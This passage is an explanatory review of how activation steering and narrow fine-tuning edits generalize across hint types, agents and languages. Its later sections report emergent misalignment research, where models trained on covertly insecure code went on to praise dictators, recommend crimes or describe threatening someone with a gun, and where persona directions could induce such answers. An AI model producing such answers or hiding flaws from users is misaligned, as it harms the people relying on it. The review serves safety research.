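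The effect was absent in the smaller Gemma-3 4B and nearly absent in Qwen-3.5 9B. Averaged over the four hints on GPQA, Qwen acknowledged the hint in 47% of answers without steering and 48% with it.

### The setting matters more than the source

Nguyen and colleagues then applied the contrastive vectors made for each hint to the other hints on GPQA. They also applied the vectors made on each question set to the other two sets, always with the professor's hint. They compared the effect of each transferred vector with the effects of the source's vector on the source and the target's own vector on the target.

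The transferred vector's effect depended mainly on the target. Across question sets, its effect had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of the target's own vector and 0.22 with its effect at the source. Across hints, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.11.

The high correlations are partly an artefact, because the transferred vector and the target's own vector were tested on the same questions and compared with the same unsteered answers. A fluke in those answers therefore shifts both results together. When Nguyen and colleagues measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.75 across question sets and 0.41 across hints. They attribute the remaining gap to the small samples. This explanation is convincing for the question sets but uncertain for the hints.

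Raj's sycophancy experiments show something similar. Half of his questions came with opinions about research on language processing and half with political opinions, and he tested vectors from each half on the other. When steering Llama 3.1 against sycophancy, the research vector moved research questions by 26 points and political ones by 7, while the political vector moved research questions by 9 points and political ones by 3. Research questions therefore responded more to both vectors in Llama 3.1, but political questions did in Qwen2.5.

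Across all four models, 14 of 16 such transfers went in the intended direction, and 9 were statistically clear. Among the vectors that clearly worked at their source, the median transfer kept 46.5% of the effect. However, Raj chose the layer and strength using a mix of both kinds of question, so the target questions were not fully held out.

This complicates the idea of a transfer rate. The transfer was a success by Tan and colleagues' relative steerability, because the political questions' own vector moved them by only 3 points, even though the drop from 26 points to 7 looks like poor transfer.

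### When there is nothing to transfer

Gemma-3 4B's vectors had almost no effect on the hints they came from, and almost none on other hints. This isn't a failure to generalize, because a vector that has captured nothing useful won't work anywhere. Testing such a vector on other hints can't show how far a working edit would reach, so researchers need to check its effect on the original hints first.

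Qwen seems to be an exception. Vectors made on BBH and MMLU had no effect on those sets but slightly raised acknowledgment on GPQA. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a vector can capture something useful even where it has no visible effect. If so, a null result on the source dataset could mean that the model's behaviour there is hard to change, rather than that the vector captured nothing useful.

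The evidence for this is weak. With Qwen's own vector, 15% of the 136 GPQA answers began to mention the hint and 10% stopped. The net gain of 5 points has a margin of error of about 7 points at 90% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues compared all the GPQA results for this hint with the same unsteered answers, so several small gains in a row are weaker evidence than they seem.

Their choice of layer is a weakness throughout. For each combination of questions and hint, they used the layer at which a linear classifier best predicted acknowledgment on the test questions, so those questions were part of the discovery set. This probably didn't inflate the results much, since the classifier's accuracy was unrelated to how well steering worked. But Gemma-3 12B's layer was 3 for BBH, 10 for MMLU and 15 for GPQA, so some of the difference between question sets may come from using different layers.

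The tests are also fairly narrow, because every prompt was a multiple-choice question with a hint towards a wrong answer. They don't show whether the same vector would make a model admit that it had cut corners in a piece of code.

### Similar directions, different effects

The cosine similarity between two vectors did not reliably predict whether they had the same effect. In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors for three of the four hints had similarities of 0.49 to 0.82. The vector from BBH had a similarity of only 0.04 with the one from MMLU, but it still worked on MMLU. The optimised vectors were almost at right angles to the contrastive and synthetic ones and had similar effects. In Qwen, vectors from different question sets had similarities of 0.30 to 0.64, yet they had no effect on two of the three sets.

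This can happen because cosine similarity counts every difference between two vectors, but in the formula for small edits, *λ* ∇*f* · *v*, only the part of the vector that lies along the gradient affects the score. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1). The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, yet each raises the score by *λ*. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, −1) have a similarity of 0.71, but the second has no effect.

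Raj tested whether steering a model towards one behaviour, such as corrigibility, also changed another, across 1,176 combinations of model, layer and pair of behaviours. The cosine similarity between the two behaviours' steering vectors had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the change in the second behaviour. It weakly predicted the direction of that change and barely predicted its size.

### From chat to agents that use tools

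A language-model agent calls tools to read files, search the web or send messages, often over many steps. An edit made from chat questions would have to keep working in prompts full of tool descriptions and results, and over long runs, where one endless answer like those in Raj's experiment could stop the agent.

The most direct tests of this kind are very recent. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) studies this question and cites an earlier paper, *Present but Rescaled*, whose title suggests that a chat vector still works in an agent but with a different strength. According to the 2026 paper's subtitle, a single ratio of effects can't separate potency from efficacy. In pharmacology, potency is how small a dose produces an effect, and efficacy is how large the effect can get.

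The distinction is useful for any transfer test. Suppose a vector raises a behaviour by 20 points in chat and by 10 in an agent at the same strength. If doubling the strength in the agent also gives 20 points, the vector is only less potent there. If the effect stays at 10 points at every strength, the vector cannot affect part of the behaviour there.

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) uses a controlled set of contrasting requests to find a direction that affects whether a model calls a tool. The direction still worked on new tasks, interfaces and forms of request, including τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. The τ²-Bench test is stronger evidence than the tests in other domains because it applied the original direction at fixed strengths. In the other domains, the researchers first adjusted the strength on examples from the new domain, so those examples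 belong to the discovery set.

*Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) tests a similar vector against a demanding standard. The researchers made the vector from a few thousand requests to a model with several tools, then applied it unchanged to tools outside that set, such as translation, stock prices and sending email. For comparison, they made a separate vector for each tool. If there is one general direction for calling tools, the shared vector should work at least as well on a new tool as that tool's own vector, meaning its relative steerability should be 1 or more.

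A vector that passed would control how readily an agent calls tools, but an agent can call tools more or less often while pursuing the same goal. To test an objective edit, researchers would have to look at what the agent does with its tools. For example, they could steer a model towards honesty using chat questions, give it a tool that sometimes fails, and count how often it reports the failure instead of inventing a result.

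## New languages

Translating a prompt changes almost every word but keeps the meaning, so it is a cleaner test of whether an edit generalizes than switching tasks, which changes both. If a vector for politeness works on English letters but fails on the same letters in Chinese, a change in content can't explain the failure. The model may, however, be failing because it is worse at everything in Chinese.

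### The shared-representation hypothesis

According to *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, modern language models have components specific to each language alongside shared, language-independent representations of concepts. If a behaviour depends on the shared part, a vector found in one language should work in others. Let *v*₉ be the steering vector made from examples in language *g*, and suppose

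*v*₉ = *u* + *r*₉

where *u* is the same in every language and *r*₉ has an effect only in language *g*. If *r*₉ is always zero, it doesn't matter which language a vector comes from. If *u* is zero, a vector does nothing outside its own language.

If both parts exist, averaging the vectors from several languages should help, because the *u* parts add up while the *r*₉ parts partly cancel. Suppose *u* and each *r*₉ have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another. Then one language's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with *u*, and the average of five languages' vectors has 0.91.

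In an early test, *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) steered models to write a sentence about a topic, such as animals, in a chosen language. Vectors made in English worked best, even better than those made in the output language. The paper concludes that the representations aren't fully universal and that the models choose topic-related words in English.

### Figures of speech in six languages

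Figures of speech are a harder test than topics because idioms rarely keep their meaning when translated word for word. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German, using Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-3-8B-Instruct.

For each language and figure of speech, researchers averaged a model's activations over up to 500 examples, then subtracted the average over as many literal image captions in the same language. They gave the model new literal captions and asked it, in the target language and without mentioning style, to continue the sentence. They measured the share of continuations that contained the intended figure of speech, as judged by a second model, DeepSeek-v4-flash. A person who labeled 800 English and Chinese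 outputs without seeing that model's labels agreed with it on 93.5% of them.

The data covered idiom, metaphor and irony in all six languages, which gives 30 ordered pairs of different languages for each, and sarcasm in four languages, which gives 12 more. That makes 102 comparisons per model and 408 in total. On average, a vector from another language raised the share from 12.1% to 20.4%. The share showed a statistically clear rise in 233 comparisons and a clear fall in 6.

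The gain varied widely around the average. It was 17.2 points for metaphor, 5.6 for idiom, 5.1 for irony and 1.0 for sarcasm. It was about 12 points in the two Qwen models but only 3.5 in Llama.

These are the results for Qwen3-8B, in per cent, averaged over the figures of speech. The last column shows the results when the researchers asked the model for the figure of speech directly.

| Language | Unsteered | Vector from this language | Vectors from other languages | Direct request |
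|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2 | 21.9 | 26.0 | 62.5 |
| Chinese | 14.7 | 28.0 | 24.1 | 44.7 |
| Bengali | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 20.8 |
| Spanish | 5.4 | 12.9 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| Italian | 7.6 | 23.2 | 16.4 | 55.2 |
| German | 7.8 | 20.2 | 27.2 | 65.7 |

Borrowed vectors did better than the language's own vector in English, Spanish and German. Over all four models, they did at least as well in 10 of 24 combinations of model and language. The average over the 24 combinations was 11.3% without steering, 20.1% with the language's own vector and 19.4% with borrowed vectors, so borrowed vectors kept about 92% of the gain from the language's own vector.

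The gain looks smaller when compared with the result of the direct request. If that result is treated as the ceiling, borrowed vectors had a transfer score of about 0.34 in German, 0.30 in English and −0.03 in Bengali. Qwen3-8B can write some figurative Bengali when asked, so lack of skill doesn't fully explain why steering failed in Bengali.

Steering also raised the share of mostly or wholly incoherent continuations in Qwen3-8B from 1.5% to 20.9%. Counting only reasonably coherent continuations lowers the model's average gain from 11.4 points to 9.4.

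### How to read a source-by-target table

Liu and colleagues show their results as a grid with a column for each language a vector came from and a row for each language they tested it in. The small grid below has invented numbers that resemble those for Qwen3-8B. Each number is the gain over the unsteered model, in percentage points.

| Tested in | English vector | German vector | Bengali vector |
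|---|---|---|---|
| English | **12** | 5 | 20 |
| German | 14 | **12** | 26 |
| Bengali | −1 | 0 | **2** |

The bold diagonal cells show each vector's effect in its own language. Each column shows one vector's effect across languages, and each row shows the effects of all the vectors in one language. The Bengali vector adds only 2 points in Bengali, so it would look weak if tested only there. But it adds 20 points in English and 26 in German, so the vector is strong and Bengali is hard to steer.

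Relative steerability is a cell's value divided by the diagonal value in its row. For the English vector in German, it is 14/12, or about 1.2. In the Bengali row it is −0.5, but this means little because even Bengali's own vector barely works in Bengali.

The real averages show a similar split. This table weights idiom, metaphor and irony equally, which all six languages have. Without this adjustment, languages with sarcasm data would look worse, because sarcasm hardly responds to steering.

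| Language | Qwen3-8B, as source | Qwen3-8B, as target | Ministral, as source | Ministral, as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.2 | 20.4 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Chinese | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Bengali | 22.6 | −0.7 | 10.5 | 6.0 |
| Spanish | 9.5 | 14.0 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| Italian | 16.5 | 11.8 | 6.4 | 9.7 |
| German | 6.7 | 19.4 | 5.9 | 11.6 |

In Qwen3-8B, the languages that work best as sources work worst as targets, partly because each language's source average leaves out that language as a target. Bengali's average leaves out Bengali, the hardest target, while German's leaves out German, one of the easiest. If only the target mattered, Bengali would average 15.6 points as a source and German 11.6, a gap of 4 points. The actual gap is 16 points, so most of it comes from differences between the vectors.

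English is a poor source language here, the worst of the six in two of the four models. This conflicts with the earlier finding that English vectors work best, though that test concerned topics. The results also only partly support Nguyen and colleagues' finding that the target language mattered much more than the source. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) supports it more closely. It moved fine-tuned weight updates between languages and found that success depended mainly on how receptive the target language was.

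### What the vectors have in common

Liu and colleagues tested the shared part directly. For each target language, they averaged the vectors from the other languages. They also removed the part of the target's own vector that lay along this average, then scaled the remainder back to full length.

The average did at least as well as the language's own vector in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language. The remainder did worse than the full vector in all 24. These results would be expected if *u* accounts for much of the vector's effect and averaging gives a less noisy estimate of *u*.

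The results for metaphor in Qwen3-8B varied by language. In English, the average of the other languages' vectors raised the rate of metaphor by 53.8 points, English's own vector raised it by 29.6, and the remainder lowered it by 7.6. In Italian, the average raised the rate by 27.8 points, Italian's own vector by 55.8, and the remainder by 48.0. Most of what steers Italian metaphor therefore seems to be missing from the other languages' vectors.

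The remainder may reflect the dataset as much as the language. It lowered the rate of metaphor in all four models only in English and Spanish, and the metaphors for both languages came from the same collection. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need two independent collections in one language.

It is also unclear what the shared part represents. When Liu and colleagues steered English and Chinese text with averages made for the wrong figures of speech, the rate rose from 16.1% to 22.8%, while the right ones raised it to 25.3%. Much of the shared direction may therefore represent something like "not an image caption". They tested this explanation in a small experiment on one model, using 50 pairs of sentences per language that had the same meaning, one metaphorical and one literal. The Chinese pairs raised metaphor in English text from 30% to 83%, so for metaphor at least,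 the effect doesn't depend on captions.

### Positive and negative sentiment

*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) included languages with much less training text, such as Hausa and Sundanese. It used three small models that had not been trained to chat. Its vector was the average activation for strongly positive words minus the average for strongly negative ones. One version used only English words, and the other pooled words from all 11 languages in the study.

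The models then continued neutral prompts, such as one about someone turning on a computer. A continuation counted as a success if it had the intended sentiment and stayed in the language of the prompt. Here are the success rates for six of the languages, in per cent:

| Language | Gemma-3-4B, English vector | Gemma-3-4B, pooled vector | Qwen3-4B, English vector | Qwen3-4B, pooled vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
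| English | 95.0 | 94.3 | 44.5 | 45.1 |
| Chinese | 86.8 | 86.2 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| Indonesian | 82.3 | 82.0 | 42.9 | 46.8 |
| Basque | 54.7 | 60.7 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Hausa | 54.6 | 58.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Sundanese | 25.6 | 27.2 | 4.7 | 5.7 |

The English vector carried over well to some languages and hardly at all to others. Across all 11 languages tested in Gemma, the average success rate was 68.0% with the English vector and 69.0% with the pooled one. Laurent and colleagues overstate the benefit of pooling when they call it a "critical enabler" for languages with less training text.

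They didn't make a vector from Sundanese words alone, so the low score for Sundanese could mean that the English vector doesn't fit or that Gemma is hard to steer in Sundanese. They also tried three sets of layers for each language and reported the one with the highest success rate. The test prompts were part of the discovery set.

Liu and colleagues also found that steering strength doesn't automatically carry over to new languages. In Gemma, the pooled vector had a length of about 5,000, while activations for Javanese text typically had a length of about 2,000. At the highest strength, steering made the Javanese output incoherent. They reduced this problem by scaling the strength to the size of the activations for prompts in the target language.

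### The assistant in 31 languages

A chat model's usual persona resembles an objective more than a figure of speech does, because it affects how the model responds to every request. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) had Qwen3-32B answer questions in 31 languages, first as itself and then while playing roles such as a soldier or a shaman. The difference in average activations between the two sets of answers gives an "assistant" direction for each language.

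The cosine similarity with the English direction ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise between runs is too small to explain the Swahili value. The directions from two separate runs had a similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili, so if the two languages shared one direction and differed only by this noise, their similarity would be about √(0.969 × 0.886), or 0.93.

Languages with more text on the web generally had directions closer to the English one, with an average similarity of 0.846 for well-covered languages and 0.577 for the least covered. Chinese was an exception at 0.621, even though a Chinese company developed the model. Nguyen and colleagues found with their vectors for admitting to a hint that different directions can still have similar effects, so these figures don't measure how well steering would transfer.

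Yoo and colleagues also examined a safeguard that raises activations to a fixed minimum along the English assistant direction. With the minimum set from English data, the average activations of the model's ordinary answers were above it in English but below it in each of the other 30 languages, so the safeguard would also change ordinary answers in those languages. Testing only in English would miss this failure of locality.

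Weight edits can also transfer a persona across languages. *Personality Vector* (2025) reports that weight changes learned from English dialogue shifted the personalities of a Korean and a Chinese model in the intended direction.

Distance between languages seems to matter. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) found that transfer is weaker when two languages' representations are further apart. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), a language's own vector raised the average score on a mathematics test to 65.9, compared with 63.6 for the nearest language's vector and 62.4 for a random one. The farthest language's vector did no better than the random one, at 62.1. But these vectors represent languages, not behaviours, so one would expect them to transfer poorly.

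### What the model learned in the source language

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found that refusal directions from languages well covered by safety training carried over to other languages, but those from two low-resource languages did not.

A direction can transfer only if the model learned the behaviour in the source language. If it didn't, as with Gemma-3 4B's vectors for admitting to a hint, a failure to transfer isn't evidence against shared representations.

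A model can have learned a behaviour that it rarely produces. Qwen3-8B almost never wrote figurative Bengali unprompted, yet its Bengali vectors were the best source. People wrote the examples used to make those vectors, so the model only had to represent the difference between figurative and literal Bengali as it read them.

Pooling several languages makes an edit less dependent on any one of them. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used five languages to find a direction linked to prohibited tool calls, then tested it in Arabic, which they had not used to find or tune it. Steering with this direction reduced prohibited calls in Arabic by about 22 percentage points in one Llama model. They measured the effect on legitimate tool use only in English, so the effect in Arabic is unknown.

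## Narrow training that changes behaviour widely

Most of the steering vectors in the last two sections lost some of their effect in new tasks or languages. Narrow training sometimes has the opposite problem and changes how a model behaves on subjects that weren't in the training examples.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained chat models on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes that the user didn't ask for and isn't told about. The models then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things unrelated to code, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

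A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes garbled text. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48. The researchers fixed the 48 questions in advance but picked the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, so 6% is the better estimate of how widely the behaviour changed.

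The effect did not appear in a control experiment that trained models on secure code. It largely disappeared in a second control, where the examples presented nearly identical insecure code as material for a security course. The models must therefore have responded to what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

### How common it is

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained versions of each open model on insecure and on secure code, using two random seeds, and had them complete 240 neutral sentences. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 continued with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

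A judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared the insecure-code version of each model with its secure-code version to control for the damage that any further training can do. GPT-4o showed the effect, but only two of the open models showed it with both seeds, and three others showed it with one. The two seeds gave gaps of 3.1 and 4.4 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, and 1.0 and 1.2 points for Qwen3-235B.

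The subject of the training examples also matters, so a model that seems unaffected by one kind of narrow data may still be affected by another. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on medical data but never after training on insecure code.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models at several points during training. Most learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping early kept at least 90% of the coding skill without measurable misalignment. The researchers conclude that proper training practices can avoid the problem. This is too confident, because they chose the stopping points with the same 240 sentences they used to show that the models were safe, so those sentences belong to the discovery set. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped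 Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

The measured rates of misalignment are uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites a study in which the rate changed substantially when the same answers were scored with different judges or thresholds. The usual measure also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

### A direction that different models share

One explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and narrow training strengthens a bad one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for the feature that best steered the original model towards misalignment. In the training documents, that feature was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so the paper calls it the "toxic persona" feature.

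In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Narrow training strengthened features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened those linked to the assistant's identity. Steering a single feature made models that had not had the narrow training give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. It also returned misaligned models almost to their original rate of such answers.

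If this is right, training on different kinds of bad advice should strengthen the same thing. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports an earlier finding that models trained on different data converge on one linear representation of general misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three narrowly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. It found three attention heads (components that move information between words) that mattered in all three versions. Activations from these heads in one version could partly replace those in another.

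Nadaf tested the idea on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before giving it any bad examples. The model read the same text twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one that described the speaker as careful. Because the text did not change, the difference in activations reflects who the model took the speaker to be. Nadaf did this in four domains, including code, and kept the four main directions of difference in each. On a scale where 1 means two domains have the same directions, the average overlap was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

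Nadaf then removed these persona directions from the model's activations during training on bad advice, or added them to a model that hadn't had this training:

| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Trained on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Trained on bad advice with persona directions removed | 0.0% |
| Trained on bad advice with random directions removed | 27.5% |
| Not trained on bad advice, persona directions added strongly | 45.4% |
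| Not trained on bad advice, random vector added | 0% |

Three models that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also shifted in nearly the same direction. The similarity between their shifts was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes.

This is strong evidence that a few directions in this model can cause broad misalignment. It is weaker evidence that they represent only broad misalignment, because removing them during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Removing them after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so the trained model may have had other ways to produce it. Nadaf also used only one model, in which training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for the same code in an educational setting. The control that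 was informative in the original study therefore failed here.

### Why a model might learn the broader lesson

Nadaf distinguishes two explanations for why narrow training can change behaviour widely. In the first, the examples are evidence about what kind of author wrote them, and training changes the model's general picture of the author it is imitating. In the second, training strengthens the directions that help with the narrow task, and some of them happen to affect other behaviour.

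To compare them, Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four domains instead of one. If the data is evidence about the author, four kinds of bad advice should be stronger evidence than one. Measured by the probabilities of prepared answers, the mixture produced more broad misalignment than its parts would predict. But the extra was only about a tenth of the total effect, and the judge's ratings of the model's own answers didn't clearly show it.

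A related explanation is that the broad change is easier to learn, because "give bad advice" is a simpler rule than "give bad advice about medicine but not about anything else". *Follow the Gradient* cites an argument that the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one and fits the training data better. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites work that found broad misalignment easier to produce than narrow misalignment. This may explain why the educational version of the code did less harm, since a model can write insecure code for a security course without becoming a bad assistant.

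These results count against the view that edits usually stay local. But the effect was uneven, so they don't establish that one target controls all of a model's behaviour. In Nadaf's experiment, the rate of misaligned answers was zero on some questions and nearly half on others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also describes the spread as broad but uneven.

### Rewriting a model's preferences

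Emergent misalignment is unintended, whereas Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, deliberately changed a model's preferences and tested the change on new choices.

They measured preferences by showing the model two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and the United States introducing a carbon tax, and asking it to choose A or B. They asked each question in both orders because some models always pick the same letter when they have no preference. Averaging the answers from the two orders turns this habit into an even split.

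They then fitted a utility, a number for how much the model values an outcome. To allow for inconsistent answers, they treated each utility as a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)]

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses *x* about 84% of the time.

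The new preferences came from a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, played six US citizens with profiles drawn from census data, and each citizen voted. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to choose each option with a probability equal to its share of the vote. They also penalised changes to the model's activations on ordinary text, a form of locality constraint.

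On 2,550 test questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. These questions were not in the training set, but nearly all of their outcomes probably were. The full set of 12,746 questions compared only 373 outcomes, so the average outcome appeared in about 55 of the 10,196 training questions. If the model learned that the assembly prefers a carbon tax to a kayak and a kayak to a horse, it could infer that the assembly prefers a carbon tax to a horse. This is generalization, but only to new comparisons between the same outcomes. A harder test would exclude from training every question about, say, 75 of the outcomes.

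Mazeika and colleagues also report that the training visibly reduced the model's political bias. In another test, they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and counted how often the model answered with the option to which it gave the highest utility. This share fell from 36.6% to 30.0% after the training, which they take as a sign that the model still mostly uses its utilities. The test compares the model's free answers with its own A-or-B choices, so it can't show whether those answers match the assembly's preferences.

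The same paper reports that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed much the same across seven languages, different option labels and prompts full of software code. Running these checks on the edited Llama would show whether its new preferences are equally stable.

### Editing moral judgements and actions

Ripa and Davies (2026), in *CounterMoral*, applied fact-editing methods to moral judgements. In one example, they edited a model to complete a sentence about cheating on an exam with "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". They made about 1,200 such edits, mostly in GPT2-XL, an old and fairly small language model. These are the average scores, where 1 is perfect:

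| Method | Edited sentence | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

ROME installed almost every edit, but the new judgement usually disappeared when the researchers described the action differently, for example as "committing academic dishonesty". ROME ties an edit to the words that name its subject, which here were the description of the action.

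Judgements about other actions hardly changed with any method, but Ripa and Davies say their locality test was limited. It measured the change in a word's probability, so if the word is very unlikely both before and after the edit, the score will look excellent even if the model's most likely answer has changed.

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, found much wider effects when they edited what a model says it would do. In one scenario, the model plays a student who can either credit teammates for their work on a group project or exaggerate their own. ROME and a form of fine-tuning were highly effective at changing behaviour in the edited scenarios, towards either good or bad conduct. A single edit could also shift a model's accuracy on other moral questions, including ambiguous dilemmas, though the paper charts these scores without giving exact figures.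 Llama-3-8B's performance on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points.

A drop in moral accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model has adopted bad values. The test sets have roughly equal numbers of right and wrong actions, so an edit that makes the model give the same answer every time would bring accuracy down to about 50%. Accuracy well below 50% would be better evidence that the model's moral judgements had reversed. Damage to the model also doesn't easily explain gains in accuracy after edits towards good conduct.

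The two studies suggest that one edit could fail on a reworded version of the judgement it was meant to change, yet alter answers to other moral questions. Nobody has shown both effects in a single edit, since the studies used different models and tests.

### Why a weight change can spread further than a vector

A steering vector might seem more likely to have wide effects. Suppose training makes the simplest possible change to a layer's weights, Δ*W* = *uv*ᵀ. For an input *x*, the layer's output changes by

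Δ*W* *x* = *u*(*v* · *x*)

so the change is large only when *x* has a large component along *v*. A steering vector adds *λu* for every input. Even so, the most common steering vectors often spread less than narrow training.

One likely reason is that training selects changes by their effect on the model's output, usually in many layers and over whole answers, while an ordinary steering vector can include directions that correlate with a behaviour without causing it.

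But a vector can change behaviour just as widely if it points in the right direction. Nadaf's persona directions and Vetter and colleagues' single features produced misaligned answers on unrelated questions without any change to the weights. On this evidence, the direction matters more than whether the edit changes weights or activations.

Where the edit is made also matters, at least for edits to weights. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) trained one block of layers at a time and found that unsafe behaviour generally spread less when the block was deeper in the model. Steering vectors produced the most unsafe behaviour in the middle layers, but the choice of layer didn't consistently affect how far that behaviour spread.

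Changing fewer weights doesn't reliably keep an edit narrow, so the small size of the Craftax transplant is not evidence that its effects would stay within one task. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used people's corrections to teach agents to act without asking when there was only one suitable choice and to keep asking otherwise. In a Qwen model, a small edit taught this rule, but training 4.5 times as many weights on the same data simply taught the agent to ask less. In a Gemma model, editing 8–12 layers taught the agent never to ask, and it learned the intended rule only when the edit covered 18 of the 26 layers. The paper then tried to predict from a model's internal geometry which pattern it would follow, but the next model did the opposite.

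### Deciding whether spread is a success

As with the gem agent, whether wide effects are good depends on the scope researchers set beforehand. Misaligned answers to 6% of unrelated questions would be a serious failure of locality if Betley and colleagues had wanted a model that writes insecure code and is otherwise unchanged, but a very poor score for generality if they had wanted one that behaves maliciously everywhere.

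The study of agents' ethics shows why an edit's scope has to be explicit. Huang and colleagues define a successful edit as one that leaves the model's answers unchanged on every input outside the edited set. Yet they also present broad shifts in moral behaviour as a demonstration of what editing can do. An edit that makes a model more honest in a hundred other dilemmas fails by their definition, though a developer may want exactly that. A more useful scope would require answers to moral questions to change and answers about history or arithmetic to stay the same.

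The wording of training examples can also help limit how widely a behaviour spreads. In inoculation prompting, researchers add a request for the bad behaviour to the examples, so that the examples are weaker evidence about the assistant's character. Schreiber and Goldstein report that this cut misaligned answers from about 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini. However, targeted prompts could bring much of the behaviour back, so tests of locality also need to include prompts that might trigger it.

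## A held-out test that would separate the views

Khayatan and colleagues came close to a good test of transfer when they tried a robot edit at four distances from the data that produced it. But the edit changed an arm's speed, not its objective. Running the same kind of test on an edited objective could show which of the three views is right about a given system.

Suppose the gem agent also plays several other games and was rewarded for coins in all of them during training, but its edit towards gems still comes only from the thirty layouts of the game with rooms and doors.

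### Write down the scope

Before running any tests, the researchers write down the edit's scope. For example, when the agent can reach both a gem and a coin, it should go to the gem first in every game it plays. In a level with coins and no gems, it may collect the coins or ignore them. The scope has to specify "in every game" because a developer who wanted the agent to prefer gems only in the game with rooms would count the lack of that preference in another game as good locality.

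The scope should also protect close relatives of the target. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) separates three checks:

- General specificity: the model stays fluent and does as well as before on standard benchmarks.
- Control specificity: properties closely related to the target stay the same.
- Robust specificity: those related properties also stay the same when the inputs shift.

According to the paper, earlier work had left robust specificity almost entirely unexplored. Keys are similar to gems because both are small objects to pick up. An edit might leave the gem agent's use of keys intact in the thirty layouts but make it hoard them in larger ones.

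### Freeze the edit

The researchers then fix the layer, the strength and the direction or feature, and record them before looking at any test data. If they adjust the strength on a test maze, as Mini and colleagues did with maze 0, that maze becomes part of the discovery set. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a set of stress tests for steering, gives a good example of this step. It builds and calibrates vectors on English questions, then translates the questions into Chinese and leaves the steering mechanism unchanged. Recalibrating in Chinese would instead test whether the method can work in Chinese at all.

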